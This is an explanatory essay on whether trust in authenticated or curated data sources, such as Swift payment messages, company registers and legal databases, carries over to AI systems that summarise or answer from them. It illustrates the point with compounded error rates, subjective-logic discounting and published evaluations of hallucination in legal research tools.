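# How trust in data sources passes to the AI systems that use them

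## What institutions trust in a data source, and how AI systems use it

A trusted source is a supplier of data that an organisation relies on by convention, without checking each item. For example, banks rely on payment messages from other banks, lenders on company registers, and pilots on notices about closed runways. Some of this data, such as market prices and aeronautical notices, comes from regulated feeds, meaning that a law or a supervisor governs its production. Organisations now pass much of this data through artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which summarise it, answer questions from it or turn it into a score. People who trusted the data often trust the output as well. Whether they should depends on what they trusted about the data and what the AI system did to it.

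### One payment message, from sender to decision

Banks tell each other about payments largely through Swift, a cooperative whose network carries messages rather than money. The messages consist of codes and structured fields, and front-office staff usually need a specialist back-office team to explain them. According to Pega Academy's *Message Summarization*, a feature sold by the software company Pega uses a generative model to explain the messages in plain language, so that front-office staff can answer inquiries without the back office. Pega Academy gives no figures for how often the explanations are wrong.

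Suppose an exporter in Singapore wants to know whether a buyer in Italy has paid before it ships a machine. The buyer's bank sends a status message, the network authenticates the sender, and the exporter's bank stores the message and passes its text to an AI assistant. The message contains the code ACSP, short for "accepted, settlement in process", which means that a bank has accepted the instruction but the money is still on its way. The assistant wrongly writes that the payment has gone through. A bank employee reads this to the exporter, and the exporter ships the machine.

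The sender was genuine, nobody altered the message and the code was correct. The assistant introduced the mistake in its paraphrase, and the specialist who used to read the code no longer takes part. Some products also recommend what to do. CFOtech Asia reports that a payments tool from the vendor Finastra recommends repairs to problem payments, and that Finastra expects it to cut manual investigation time by 20% to 30%. The company did not disclose how many users the estimate is based on.

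### Why organisations trust by convention

Nobody could check every item. The Swift network carried more than 68 million messages in one day in 2025, a record, according to Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025). At one minute each, checking that day's messages by hand would take more than 140,000 people a full working day, and most of them could confirm a message only by asking the bank that sent it.

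Organisations examine the supplier instead of each item of data, or rely on someone else to examine the supplier. A licence shows that a supervisor has looked at the firm, and an audit shows that an outsider has tested its records. A contract gives the customer a claim if the data is wrong, and years of good service suggest that future data will be as good as past data. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) calls this arrangement "system trust", a term from sociology. People trust that the surrounding system has working safeguards instead of assessing each doctor or bank themselves, and they recognise its members by symbols such as a doctor's white coat. Credentials serve the same purpose for data. A credential is a mark that establishes who sent something or what process it went through, such as a digital signature, a licence or an authenticated address.

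The convention can even be a written rule, as in the facts of the Singapore High Court's *Industrial & Commercial Bank Ltd v Banco Ambrosiano Veneto S.P.A* (2001). In 1999 an employee at the Udine branch of an Italian bank used authenticated Swift messages to send a Singapore bank two standby letters of credit, which are promises by a bank to pay if a borrower does not. They came to cover US$3 million and US$12 million of lending to an accomplice and his company. Under the Singapore bank's guidelines, staff had to ask a head office in some cases whether its branch had authority to issue such a letter, but they did not have to ask, whatever the amount, if both offices were in G7 countries.

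Two officers still had enquiries sent to the Italian bank's head office, but the bank's message system re-routed both to the Udine branch, which confirmed its own authority. One officer did not notice where the answer had come from. The other did, but colleagues said that the head office must have passed the question on and that the guideline did not require the enquiry anyway.

The court held that the messages bound the Italian bank, and thought it "unrealistic" to demand that a recipient study the sender's organisation every time such a document arrives. It made exceptions for messages introduced by an outside hacker and for recipients who already know of a fraud. The ruling settled who bore the loss, but it did not change the fact that the Italian bank had never decided to issue the letters. Riccardo Luzzatto, a law professor and expert witness for that bank, had argued that Swift assures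 the authenticity of a message but not the authority of its sender. The court gave the messages a stronger legal effect than he did, but his distinction describes well what the technology could detect.

### Five properties, and what a credential establishes

When people call data reliable, they conflate authenticity and authority with other properties. It helps to separate five properties and ask which of them each credential covers.

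| Property | Question | Digital signature | Licence | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who sent the data? | Yes, while the key stays secret | No: it identifies a firm, not a message | No |
| Integrity | Has anyone altered it? | Yes, since signing | No | Not after the audit |
| Truth | Is it correct? | No | Indirectly: a supervisor found the firm fit to do the work | In part, within a margin of error |
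| Currency | Does it still hold? | No | No | Only for the date or period audited |
| Fitness | Does it suit this use? | No | Only as to which activities the firm may carry on | Only for the purpose of the audit |

The signature column follows from how digital signatures work, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out for US federal agencies. The sender's software uses a hash function to condense the data into a short digest. It then applies a secret private key to the digest to produce the signature. The recipient's software computes the digest again and tests the signature with the sender's public key. The test fails if someone has changed the data or signed with a different key. The procedure does not check whether the data is accurate or whether the holder of the key is honest, and NIST warns that the whole system's security depends on keeping the private key secret.

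The same limit applies to richer credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records to photographs, videos and documents. The records describe an item's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people or software did to it. C2PA states that provenance alone cannot show whether the content is true.

Showing that data is current also takes evidence, beginning with when it was signed. In *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, Barker (2009) wrote that a signing time included in a message gives no assurance unless the recipient can trust the clock it came from, and recommended timestamps from a trusted authority. NIST (2025) has since proposed to withdraw that guidance because other standards bodies have issued fuller versions. Even a perfect timestamp shows only when the data was signed. A bank balance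 signed on Monday is a genuine record of Monday's balance, but the balance may have changed since.

Fitness is the easiest property to overlook, because an item can have the other four and still be unsuitable for its intended use. Swift tells banks not to use free-format messages, such as the MT 199, to change payment instructions, even when the messages are authentic. Swift also warns in *Report a security issue* that scammers have misused or misrepresented authentic messages, as well as forging them.

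A licence applies to a firm and covers a range of activities. It gives a reason to expect good data in general and lets a supervisor punish bad data afterwards, but a licensed exchange can still publish a wrong price. An audit tests accuracy more directly, because someone compares the records with other evidence. But financial auditors test samples, tolerate errors too small to matter to the accounts as a whole, and report on a period that has already ended. Their opinion is of limited use to a supplier who wants to know whether a company can pay an invoice next month.

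Official registers are harder to classify, because an entry on a public record looks like an endorsement. Companies House, the British company register, notes in its *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* that its data informs millions of financial, investment and business decisions a year. Yet in guidance last updated in November 2023, it told users that it had no power to verify the accuracy of what companies sent, and that publishing information did not mean it had validated it. The law has since changed, and directors and others who control companies have had to verify their identity from 18 November 2025, as the law firm LegalVision explains. This makes the origin of filings more reliable but does less to ensure their accuracy, since a director with a confirmed identity can still file false accounts.

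### Four routes into an AI system

All these credentials apply to the item or its supplier before an AI system uses the item. AI systems take in data through training, retrieval, tool results and numerical inputs. These four routes differ considerably in what they preserve of the original item.

In training, a language model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal weights to predict what comes next. Each document shifts the weights slightly, but the model does not keep the document as a record it can look up. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, observe that training does not preserve access to sources, which leaves verification to the user. The model therefore has no stored document for a signature to authenticate. Its information also goes out of date, so a model that learned a company's directors in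 March will keep naming the one who resigned in April.

Retrieval is the usual method of grounding, which means having an AI system answer from supplied documents or records. Software splits documents into passages, indexes them, selects those that best match a question and places them in the model's input. Each passage keeps its original wording but loses its surrounding text, so a heading, a date or an exception two paragraphs later may be missing. The index is also a copy, and is only as current as its last update. Grounding gives the model the right text but does not guarantee faithfulness, which is how closely the output keeps to the content of its source.

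To get a tool result, the model sends a query to a database or another service, which returns text or structured data. The result can be fresh and exact, but it depends on the query the model wrote. If a customer wants the available balance and the model requests the booked one, the bank's database returns a correct figure, but not the one the customer wanted. If the data is signed, a gateway usually checks the signature before the data reaches the model and passes on only the text, so the model has no signature to examine.

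Systems such as fraud detectors and credit models take numerical inputs. Engineers convert units, fill in missing values and turn categories into numbers before the model combines the inputs. If a company filed its accounts late because its bookkeeper died, the model receives a 1 in a column headed "late filing", without the reason.

One system can use several routes at once, as the payment assistant does. It receives the message as a tool result or a retrieved record, but much of the knowledge it uses to interpret the code ACSP may come from training. Even a well-grounded summary therefore mixes an authenticated item with background knowledge that has no credential.

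### The output as a new claim

The Italian bank sent a code for a settlement in process. The assistant's statement that the payment had gone through was a new claim, which nobody at the bank had made. A score goes even further beyond its sources. A register may record two late filings and a change of address, but no official there has estimated that the company has a 12% chance of default. That estimate can be badly wrong even if the filings are accurate.

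Faults between a record and its reader existed before language models. Swift once warned its customers about malware that posed as the PDF reader bank staff used to view reports of their payment confirmations. When staff opened a report, the malware removed the traces of fraudulent instructions. Swift found no evidence that it created or injected new messages. The network's security could not prevent this, because staff were looking at something produced downstream of the network. An AI summary is also produced downstream of its source, though without malicious intent.

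The C2PA standard has explicit rules for derived works. A new image made from older ones can carry their credentials but also needs its own. Later viewers usually cannot validate the older images again, because the new file no longer contains the original data. The standard therefore has the software validate each older image when adding it and record the result. Few AI summaries come with anything comparable. A link to the authenticated message is useful because it lets readers compare the summary with the original, but the signature covers only the message, not the summary.

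### Trust transfer and warranted trust

Readers extend their trust anyway. Well before AI assistants, researchers called this trust transfer, which means trusting one thing because it is linked to another that is already trusted. *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003) showed in an experiment that a hyperlink from one website to another made people see the two organisations as similar and as business partners, and that these perceptions raised their trust in the linked site. *Links Are Everywhere* (Stewart and Malaga, 2003) then tested whether trust in an unknown travel company depended on the companies listed with it. In a pilot with 52 people, its average trust score was 53.6 among well-known companies, 48.9 on its own and 45.6 among unknown ones. The familiarity of the list had a significant effect overall, but the differences between individual pairs of conditions were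 not significant, so the figures are at most suggestive evidence that transfer can lower trust as well as raise it.

Trust can reasonably pass from one thing to another. For example, a newcomer recommended by a careful colleague probably deserves some credit. The resulting trust should be warranted, meaning it should match how reliable the trusted thing is for the intended use. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter condition, that the reliability must also cause the trust. It gives the example of a user who believes a model's predictions because its interface looks expensive. The predictions may be good, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but the user would still believe them if they got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023)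 distinguishes the two conditions and allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted in this causal sense.

The causal condition is hard to meet, but Jacovi and colleagues describe a practical way to test for it: measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure again. If the bank employee believes the summary because it rests on an authenticated Swift message, her trust depends on the network's reliability rather than the assistant's, and it would stay the same if her bank replaced the assistant with a much weaker one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence, makes her less likely to notice the change.

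Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust is always trust in a particular commitment, which people should state. The Italian bank committed to standing behind its message, while the assistant's task was to explain what the message meant for an exporter with a machine on the dock. An organisation that grounds an AI system in trusted sources therefore has to ask, for each use, which of the source's assurances (origin, integrity, truth, currency and fitness) still hold for the output.

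## When a source's reliability carries over to an output

The bank employee in the payment example cannot easily tell which of Swift's assurances still hold for the assistant's summary, because she cannot see how the assistant produced it. On one serious view, she can rely on the assistant anyway if competent people chose it, tested it and must answer for its mistakes, just as she relies on many other things she cannot inspect.

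### The institutional case for relying on an opaque system

This view is well developed in medicine. *Putting explainable AI in context* borrows an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum about patients who sign a consent form before surgery. They accept the form because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its years of training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes, not because the form convinces them that the surgeon is competent. The article similarly argues that an accuracy score for a medical AI system does not give doctors a reason to trust the people who designed it.

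Institutions examine experts and instruments on everyone's behalf, much as they examine data suppliers, and their track record is evidence that what they approve tends to work. This evidence does not depend on the user understanding how the approved thing works, so it applies to an opaque AI system as it does to a surgeon, whose judgement is also opaque to the patient. Users who relied on their own assessment of the system instead would often do worse, because they know less than the institution's experts.

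The view also fits how people behave. Knowles and Richards's "system trust" works this way, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reviews literature in which people regularly base their trust in an AI system on proxies, including the public and private bodies around it.

Philosophers of science disagree about whether AI breaks this arrangement. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that it does. On the usual account, a scientist who cannot check a result trusts a colleague who understands it and can answer for it, but nobody fully understands how some AI applications reach their results. *Of Opaque Oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system without that kind of trust, and gives the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reply is persuasive for AlphaFold2,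 because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction, but it is less persuasive for systems whose outputs nobody checks.

Other critics doubt the institutions. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) uses the term "institutional advantage" for cases where an organisation's standing replaces good grounds for belief and nobody notices. That standing can come from its market position or its power to issue credentials. *Institutional Opacity, Epistemic Vulnerability, and Institutional Testimonial Justice* describes large, complex institutions as generally tending to be opaque. A user who relies on an institution's approval because she cannot inspect an AI system may therefore be unable to inspect the approval process either.

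*The epistemic cost of opacity* raises a different objection. It argues that a doctor with good evidence that an opaque system is reliable still doesn't gain knowledge when the system's output leads him to a true belief. From his perspective the belief could easily have been false, so he is lucky that it is true, and luck is incompatible with knowledge. This may be right about knowledge, but a bank or hospital can act sensibly without knowledge in this strict sense if it knows how often the system is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

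The institutional case therefore holds up reasonably well where an institution has examined the system and kept evidence of what it found. It gives the bank employee much less support, because neither Swift, which authenticated the sender, nor the supervisors, who licensed the banks, assessed the assistant's paraphrases. She can rely on the judgement of whoever tested the assistant, but the standing of its data suppliers doesn't carry over to what it writes.

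### Why trust is not transitive

A relation is transitive if it passes along a chain. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara, then Ann is taller than Cara. People often assume that trust is transitive too. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued against this assumption in computer security. Their main worry was that if trust passed along automatically, Ben could add to the things Ann trusts without her consent or even her knowledge, so she could not control which risks she was taking.

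Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives the everyday example of Bob, who trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice, who trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol because she has served him very well. But Carol treated him well because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol with his car and he told Alice the truth, yet his experience was poor evidence of how Carol would treat anyone else. A vendor's demonstration of an AI assistant on tidy, routine messages can mislead a bank in the same way.

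Christianson also shows where a formal proof that trust is transitive goes wrong. He models trust as a rule of inference, in which A trusts B about a statement X if A believes X whenever A believes that B says X. Suppose that A trusts B, B trusts C, and C tells A that X is true. A might reason that B would believe X on hearing this from C, and that B is competent, so X must be true. But A wrongly assumes that C's words would mean the same to B as they do to A.

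In his counterexample, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key, and someone threatens to shut her down while Bob is offline. She gives Alice a string of characters and asks her to tell Bob that it is his key. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, but Alice would be wrong to believe that the string is Bob's key. Payment codes can cause a similar problem without deception, since a specialist and a colleague may take the same code to mean different things.

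The usual inference about AI systems is even weaker. In Christianson's examples, Bob at least has a view of Carol. In the payment example, the employee trusts Swift and the assistant uses Swift messages, but Swift has expressed no opinion about the assistant. So even if trust were transitive, the employee's trust in Swift would not extend to the assistant.

Christianson points out that reliance passes along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. In the same way, the exporter who asks the bank about a payment depends on the bank's assistant and its retrieval software without having any reason to trust them. Christianson adds that reliance need not involve trust if Alice can check the result. In his example, only Bob is allowed to issue a security certificate, but the tests behind it are public, and Alice can run them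 herself if she has the skill.

He also separates trust from jurisdiction, which is the power to make something true by saying it. If Bob allocates keys, his statement "your key is K" makes K the key. Some official sources have this power over some facts, as a registrar does over the company numbers it assigns. An assistant that reports a company's number lacks this power and can get the number wrong, so this part of a source's authority never carries over to an output.

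### Discounting a report by trust in the reporter

Trust also comes in degrees, and a reader can give some weight to a report without fully accepting it. Subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, handles this with a rule called discounting. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) summarises the rule as applying A's trust in B to B's opinion.

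An opinion about a statement x consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. Belief, b, is the weight of evidence for x. Disbelief, d, is the weight against it. Uncertainty, u, is the weight that the evidence leaves unassigned, and b, d and u add up to 1. The base rate, a, is the probability of x before any evidence about the particular case. The projected probability of x is b + a × u, so a is the fraction of the uncertainty that counts in favour of x.

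A's trust in B is itself an opinion, about whether B is a trustworthy source on x. Let t be its projected probability. In the version that Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, use, A derives a new opinion about x from B's opinion:

- A's belief is t × b.
- A's disbelief is t × d.
- A's uncertainty is 1 − t × (b + d).
- A's base rate is a, the same as B's.

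Their example runs as follows.

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Base rate | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's trust in B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B's opinion about x | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A's derived opinion about x | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The trust row gives t = 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50, so A keeps half of B's belief and disbelief, and the rest becomes uncertainty. A's probability for x is then 0.225 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.375, which is lower than B's because the low base rate now applies to more of the total. Discounting therefore moves A towards what A would have thought without B's report, not towards the opposite of what B reported.

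The calculation uses A's trust in the reporter, which in the payment example is the assistant. The common mistake is to use Swift's reliability for t instead. The base rate makes this mistake easy to miss. Jøsang and colleagues describe a tourist who knows nothing about a local but assumes that locals generally give good advice about restaurants. Her opinion of him consists entirely of uncertainty, yet a high base rate brings t close to 1. Someone who has never tested an assistant can likewise give it a base rate of 0.99 because "it uses official data". Then t is 0.99, although that figure describes the official data and there is no evidence about the assistant.

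The exact numbers may not be reliable. Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no benchmark for validating such models. In *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014) criticised an earlier version of the rule, which multiplies by A's belief in B instead of by t. In their example, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday. Alice's uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts his two opinions before combining them, but 0.449 if she combines them first, although the evidence is the same. They proposed a rule that scales down the amount of evidence instead, which removes the discrepancy.

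Discounting is also an imperfect model of AI errors. It treats a poor reporter as someone who gives A little information, whereas an assistant that misreads a correct record gives a definite but false answer. Counting how often each step goes wrong describes this failure more directly.

### A worked example with four steps

In an invented example, a lender's AI assistant uses an official register to answer 1,000 questions, each asking for the name of a company's sole director. The record correctly states who the director was when the company filed it 99.5% of the time, and it is current for this use 98% of the time. The assistant retrieves the correct record 97% of the time and states its content faithfully 95% of the time. Each rate applies only to cases in which the earlier steps succeeded.

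| Step | Success rate | Answers still right | Answers lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is right | 99.5% | 995 | 5 |
| It is current for this use | 98% | 975 | 20 |
| The assistant retrieves the correct record | 97% | 946 | 29 |
| The assistant states it faithfully | 95% | 899 | 47 |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.899, so the assistant is right about 89.9% of the time. About 101 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and only 5 of those come from false records. A lender who applied the register's 99.5% accuracy rate to the assistant would expect 5 wrong answers, about a twentieth of the actual number.

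Correcting every record would barely help, because 97 answers would still be wrong. Halving the assistant's misstatements instead would reduce that number to 78. The register's reputation therefore gives the lender little information about most of the errors, and the lender can learn the retrieval and faithfulness rates only by measuring the tool it uses.

The multiplication is exact only because each rate applies only to answers that passed the earlier steps. If a vendor tested the four steps separately, multiplying the results would be valid only if the failures were independent. Otherwise, the share of answers with no failed step could be anywhere from 89.5% to 95%. It would be 89.5% if no answer had more than one failure, and 95% if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

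The example also assumes that errors do not cancel, so one failed step always makes the answer wrong. This is reasonable when the answer is a name, although the assistant could retrieve the wrong company's record and find the same director there. Cancellation is more likely with yes-or-no questions. If an outdated record still lists a former director, and the assistant misreads it and answers that she is not a director, the answer is correct by accident. If half of the 101 answers with a failed step came out right this way, accuracy would be 94.9%. A tester who looked only at the final answers would overestimate how well the assistant reads records.

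The rates also don't hold for every set of questions. The lender may ask mostly about companies in trouble, whose directors are more likely to have resigned recently. If the records were current for only 80% of these questions, and the other rates stayed the same, the assistant would be right 73.4% of the time. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. A report that names the directors of three companies would be entirely right only 72.5% of the time, if errors about each company were independent.

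### Why two systems that read the same feed do not corroborate each other

A cautious lender might ask a second assistant and accept the answer if the two agree. Whether this helps depends on what the assistants share. Suppose both have the error rates in the example and use the same register, but make retrieval and reading mistakes independently. In 2.49% of cases, the record is false or outdated and misleads both assistants. When the record is right and current, each assistant still goes wrong 7.85% of the time, because 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.0785.

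Both assistants are therefore wrong in 0.0249 + 0.9751 × 0.0785² = 0.031 of cases, or 31 in 1,000. Someone who treated their errors as independent would square the overall error rate of 10.14% and expect 10 in 1,000. The gap widens with a third assistant.

| Assistants | All wrong per 1,000, if fully independent | All wrong per 1,000, with a shared register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 31 |
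| 3 | 1 | 25 |

However many assistants the lender adds, the last column never falls below 25, the number of questions for which the register is wrong or out of date. These errors are also the hardest to notice, because two assistants that correctly read the same outdated record will give the same wrong name, and the lender will take their agreement as confirmation. If they misread a record independently, they will usually give different names, which alerts the lender to a problem.

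A second assistant is still useful because it can reveal where the first misread a source. This benefit shrinks if both products run on the same underlying model or search the same index, even under different brand names, because they may then make the same mistakes.

Škorić and colleagues define two observations as independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. Combining dependent evidence counts some of it twice. In subjective logic, eight observations in favour of a statement and none against give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. If two systems report the same eight observations and an analyst counts them as sixteen, belief rises to 0.89 and uncertainty falls to 0.11, although nobody has observed anything new.

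Jøsang and colleagues compare this to a jury, where adding jurors does not make the verdict more certain, because they have all seen the same evidence. For such cases, the researchers average the opinions, which would leave the belief in the example at 0.80. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework that applies subjective logic to neural networks, also combines opinions differently depending on whether the sources are correlated or independent.

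The Singapore bank made this mistake without any AI. The Udine branch answered the enquiries meant for its head office, and the bank's staff mistook a repeat of the first opinion for a second one. For the lender, a useful second source would be a recent document from the company or a call to the director, since either could show that the register is out of date.

### When the transfer is sound

A source's reliability is a good guide to an output's reliability when the AI system adds few errors of its own. Suppose the assistant in the example retrieved the correct record 99.9% of the time and stated it faithfully 99.9% of the time. About 27 of the 1,000 answers would then be wrong, 25 of them because of errors in the register. How often the register was right and current would therefore closely predict how often the assistant was right.

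A system with a narrow task can be almost as reliable as its source. Software that replaces the code ACSP with one fixed sentence can go wrong in only a few ways, and a specialist can approve the sentence once for all later messages. An assistant that writes a new explanation for each message can make a different mistake in each one. A default score can't even be checked against the register, because the register contains no figure to compare it with.

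Even with a narrow task, someone has to measure faithfulness by comparing outputs with their sources. Small tests can miss errors. If a tester checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty such samples would contain none. The test questions should also resemble the ones people will ask, and the result may no longer hold after the vendor next updates the model.

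Links to sources do not replace this measurement. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) defines "epistemic access" as a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output, and argues that citations alone do not provide it. The bank employee may have a link to the original payment message but be unable to read the code. A back-office specialist can use the same link to check the summary, so she can rely on it without trusting it, much as Alice can rely on Bob's certificate when she can run the tests herself.

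Finally, the purpose has to stay the same. A register may be reliable on whom a company last reported as its director. But if the lender asks who can sign a loan agreement this afternoon, it also needs to know about unfiled resignations and any limits on the director's authority. The assistant could therefore name the wrong person even if it copies the record correctly.

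## How much reliability AI tools keep when they use curated sources

The error rates in the lender example were invented, but researchers have measured real ones. The best evidence comes from law. American lawyers rely heavily on Lexis, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw, from Thomson Reuters, which are databases of cases, statutes and commentary. Both companies sell AI tools that answer questions from these databases, and both have cited the databases as a reason to trust the answers. In 2023 Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations, or false statements generated by AI, "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

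### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned points on which courts differ or the law has changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should have corrected.

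The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An accurate answer was correct and cited sources that supported it. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. An incomplete answer was a refusal or a correct statement without citations. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

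| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Grounding helped, since all three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general model that answered the same questions without any documents. But Ask Practical Law AI, which had the most tightly curated collection, was not the most reliable. It searches only articles that Thomson Reuters commissions from its own lawyers. It often failed to give a complete answer, and when it gave one, it was wrong about as often as the Westlaw tool.

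LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that was defensible only in that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that a different judge had decided. Four other kinds of error remain possible even when the cited source exists.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from the 2024 tests |
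|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The tool answers from a document that does not address or govern the question | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term |
| Wrong passage | The document is relevant, but the tool uses a part that does not give the answer | Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping as law, using background material from the judgment that struck it down |
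| Unfaithful statement | The answer contradicts the passage or adds to it | The Westlaw tool attributed a rule about loan collateral to a Supreme Court case that held the opposite |
| Missing context | The answer omits something that changes what the passage means for the question | Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it |

The boundaries are not sharp, since the camping answer also lacks context, but the distinction matters because different checks catch different errors. Comparing an answer with its cited passage shows whether the answer misstates the passage, but not whether another court has since overruled the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should ask whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant court, date and stage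 of proceedings.

Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinations by cause, using their own overlapping categories. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from the Westlaw tool. Reasoning errors, such as mistaking a defendant's statement for the court's, contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. The researchers had to infer these causes from the lists of retrieved documents because the companies did not disclose which passages the models received. Even so, the tools failed at different steps despite using databases of similar standing, and a law firm could not have predicted this difference from the quality of the databases.

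The Westlaw tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to be wrong. Several of its answers repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to overruled cases, to protect lawyers from bad law, but left in the sentences that relied on them. That would make the bad law harder to trace.

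These figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the tests came before LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The researchers also chose difficult questions and did not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

### What newer legal evaluations add

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer features that survey the law of all fifty US states. They used 1,647 true-or-false questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. They took the correct answers from a compilation that government attorneys spend more than six months preparing each year.

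Lexis+ AI, through its Protégé tool, answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly. Answering "true" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed, but half of its "true" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules, though 69% of its "true" answers were right.

Many of Westlaw's errors involved real statutes. When asked whether states could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, the tool cited laws that allow deductions for child support. Its 300-character limit on questions may have contributed, since it forced the researchers to shorten the background they gave. Lexis+ AI accepted the full background, yet 12 of 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The statutes had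 not changed, so the difference came from how the product searched or read them.

The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop. It keeps each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and place in the legal code, which ordinary retrieval often separates. STARA scored 83%. The researchers then examined 181 cases in which it had found a rule missing from the government compilation, and it was right in 135 of them. Correcting for the attorneys' omissions raised its score to 92%.

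This comparison favours STARA, because the researchers did not recheck all of the commercial tools' errors in the same way. They did check 47 of Westlaw's apparent false positives, across three questions, and found that 5 were correct. If that share held for all 596 of its apparent false positives, the correction would add about four percentage points to Westlaw's score, leaving it far behind STARA. Systems using the same body of law can differ greatly in accuracy, depending on how they prepare and search it. STARA still made errors of context, such as giving a Michigan benefit formula without indicating that it covers only claims from before October 2000.

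The omissions also mean that a tester who used the compilation as an answer key without checking it would have marked many of STARA's correct answers as errors. Government specialists wrote the compilation, and people trust that kind of source by convention.

Human researchers also make mistakes with good sources, so a tool should not have to be perfect to be worth using. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI compared three specialist legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 210 research questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the specialist tools scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. The specialist tools' databases gave them no overall advantage in accuracy over ChatGPT, but they scored higher for the quality of their cited sources, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's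 70%. The results do not cover the market's main products, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) built eight systems by combining two search methods with four language models, so they could change one component at a time. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. With the same source (the data protection regulation) and the same model (OpenAI's GPT-5), the share was 20% when the system searched by keyword and 36% when it searched by similarity of meaning.

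As with the lender's three-company report, small error rates added up over long answers. The keyword version with GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per answer on the regulation. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20% of its answers contained at least one such claim. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates are out of date.

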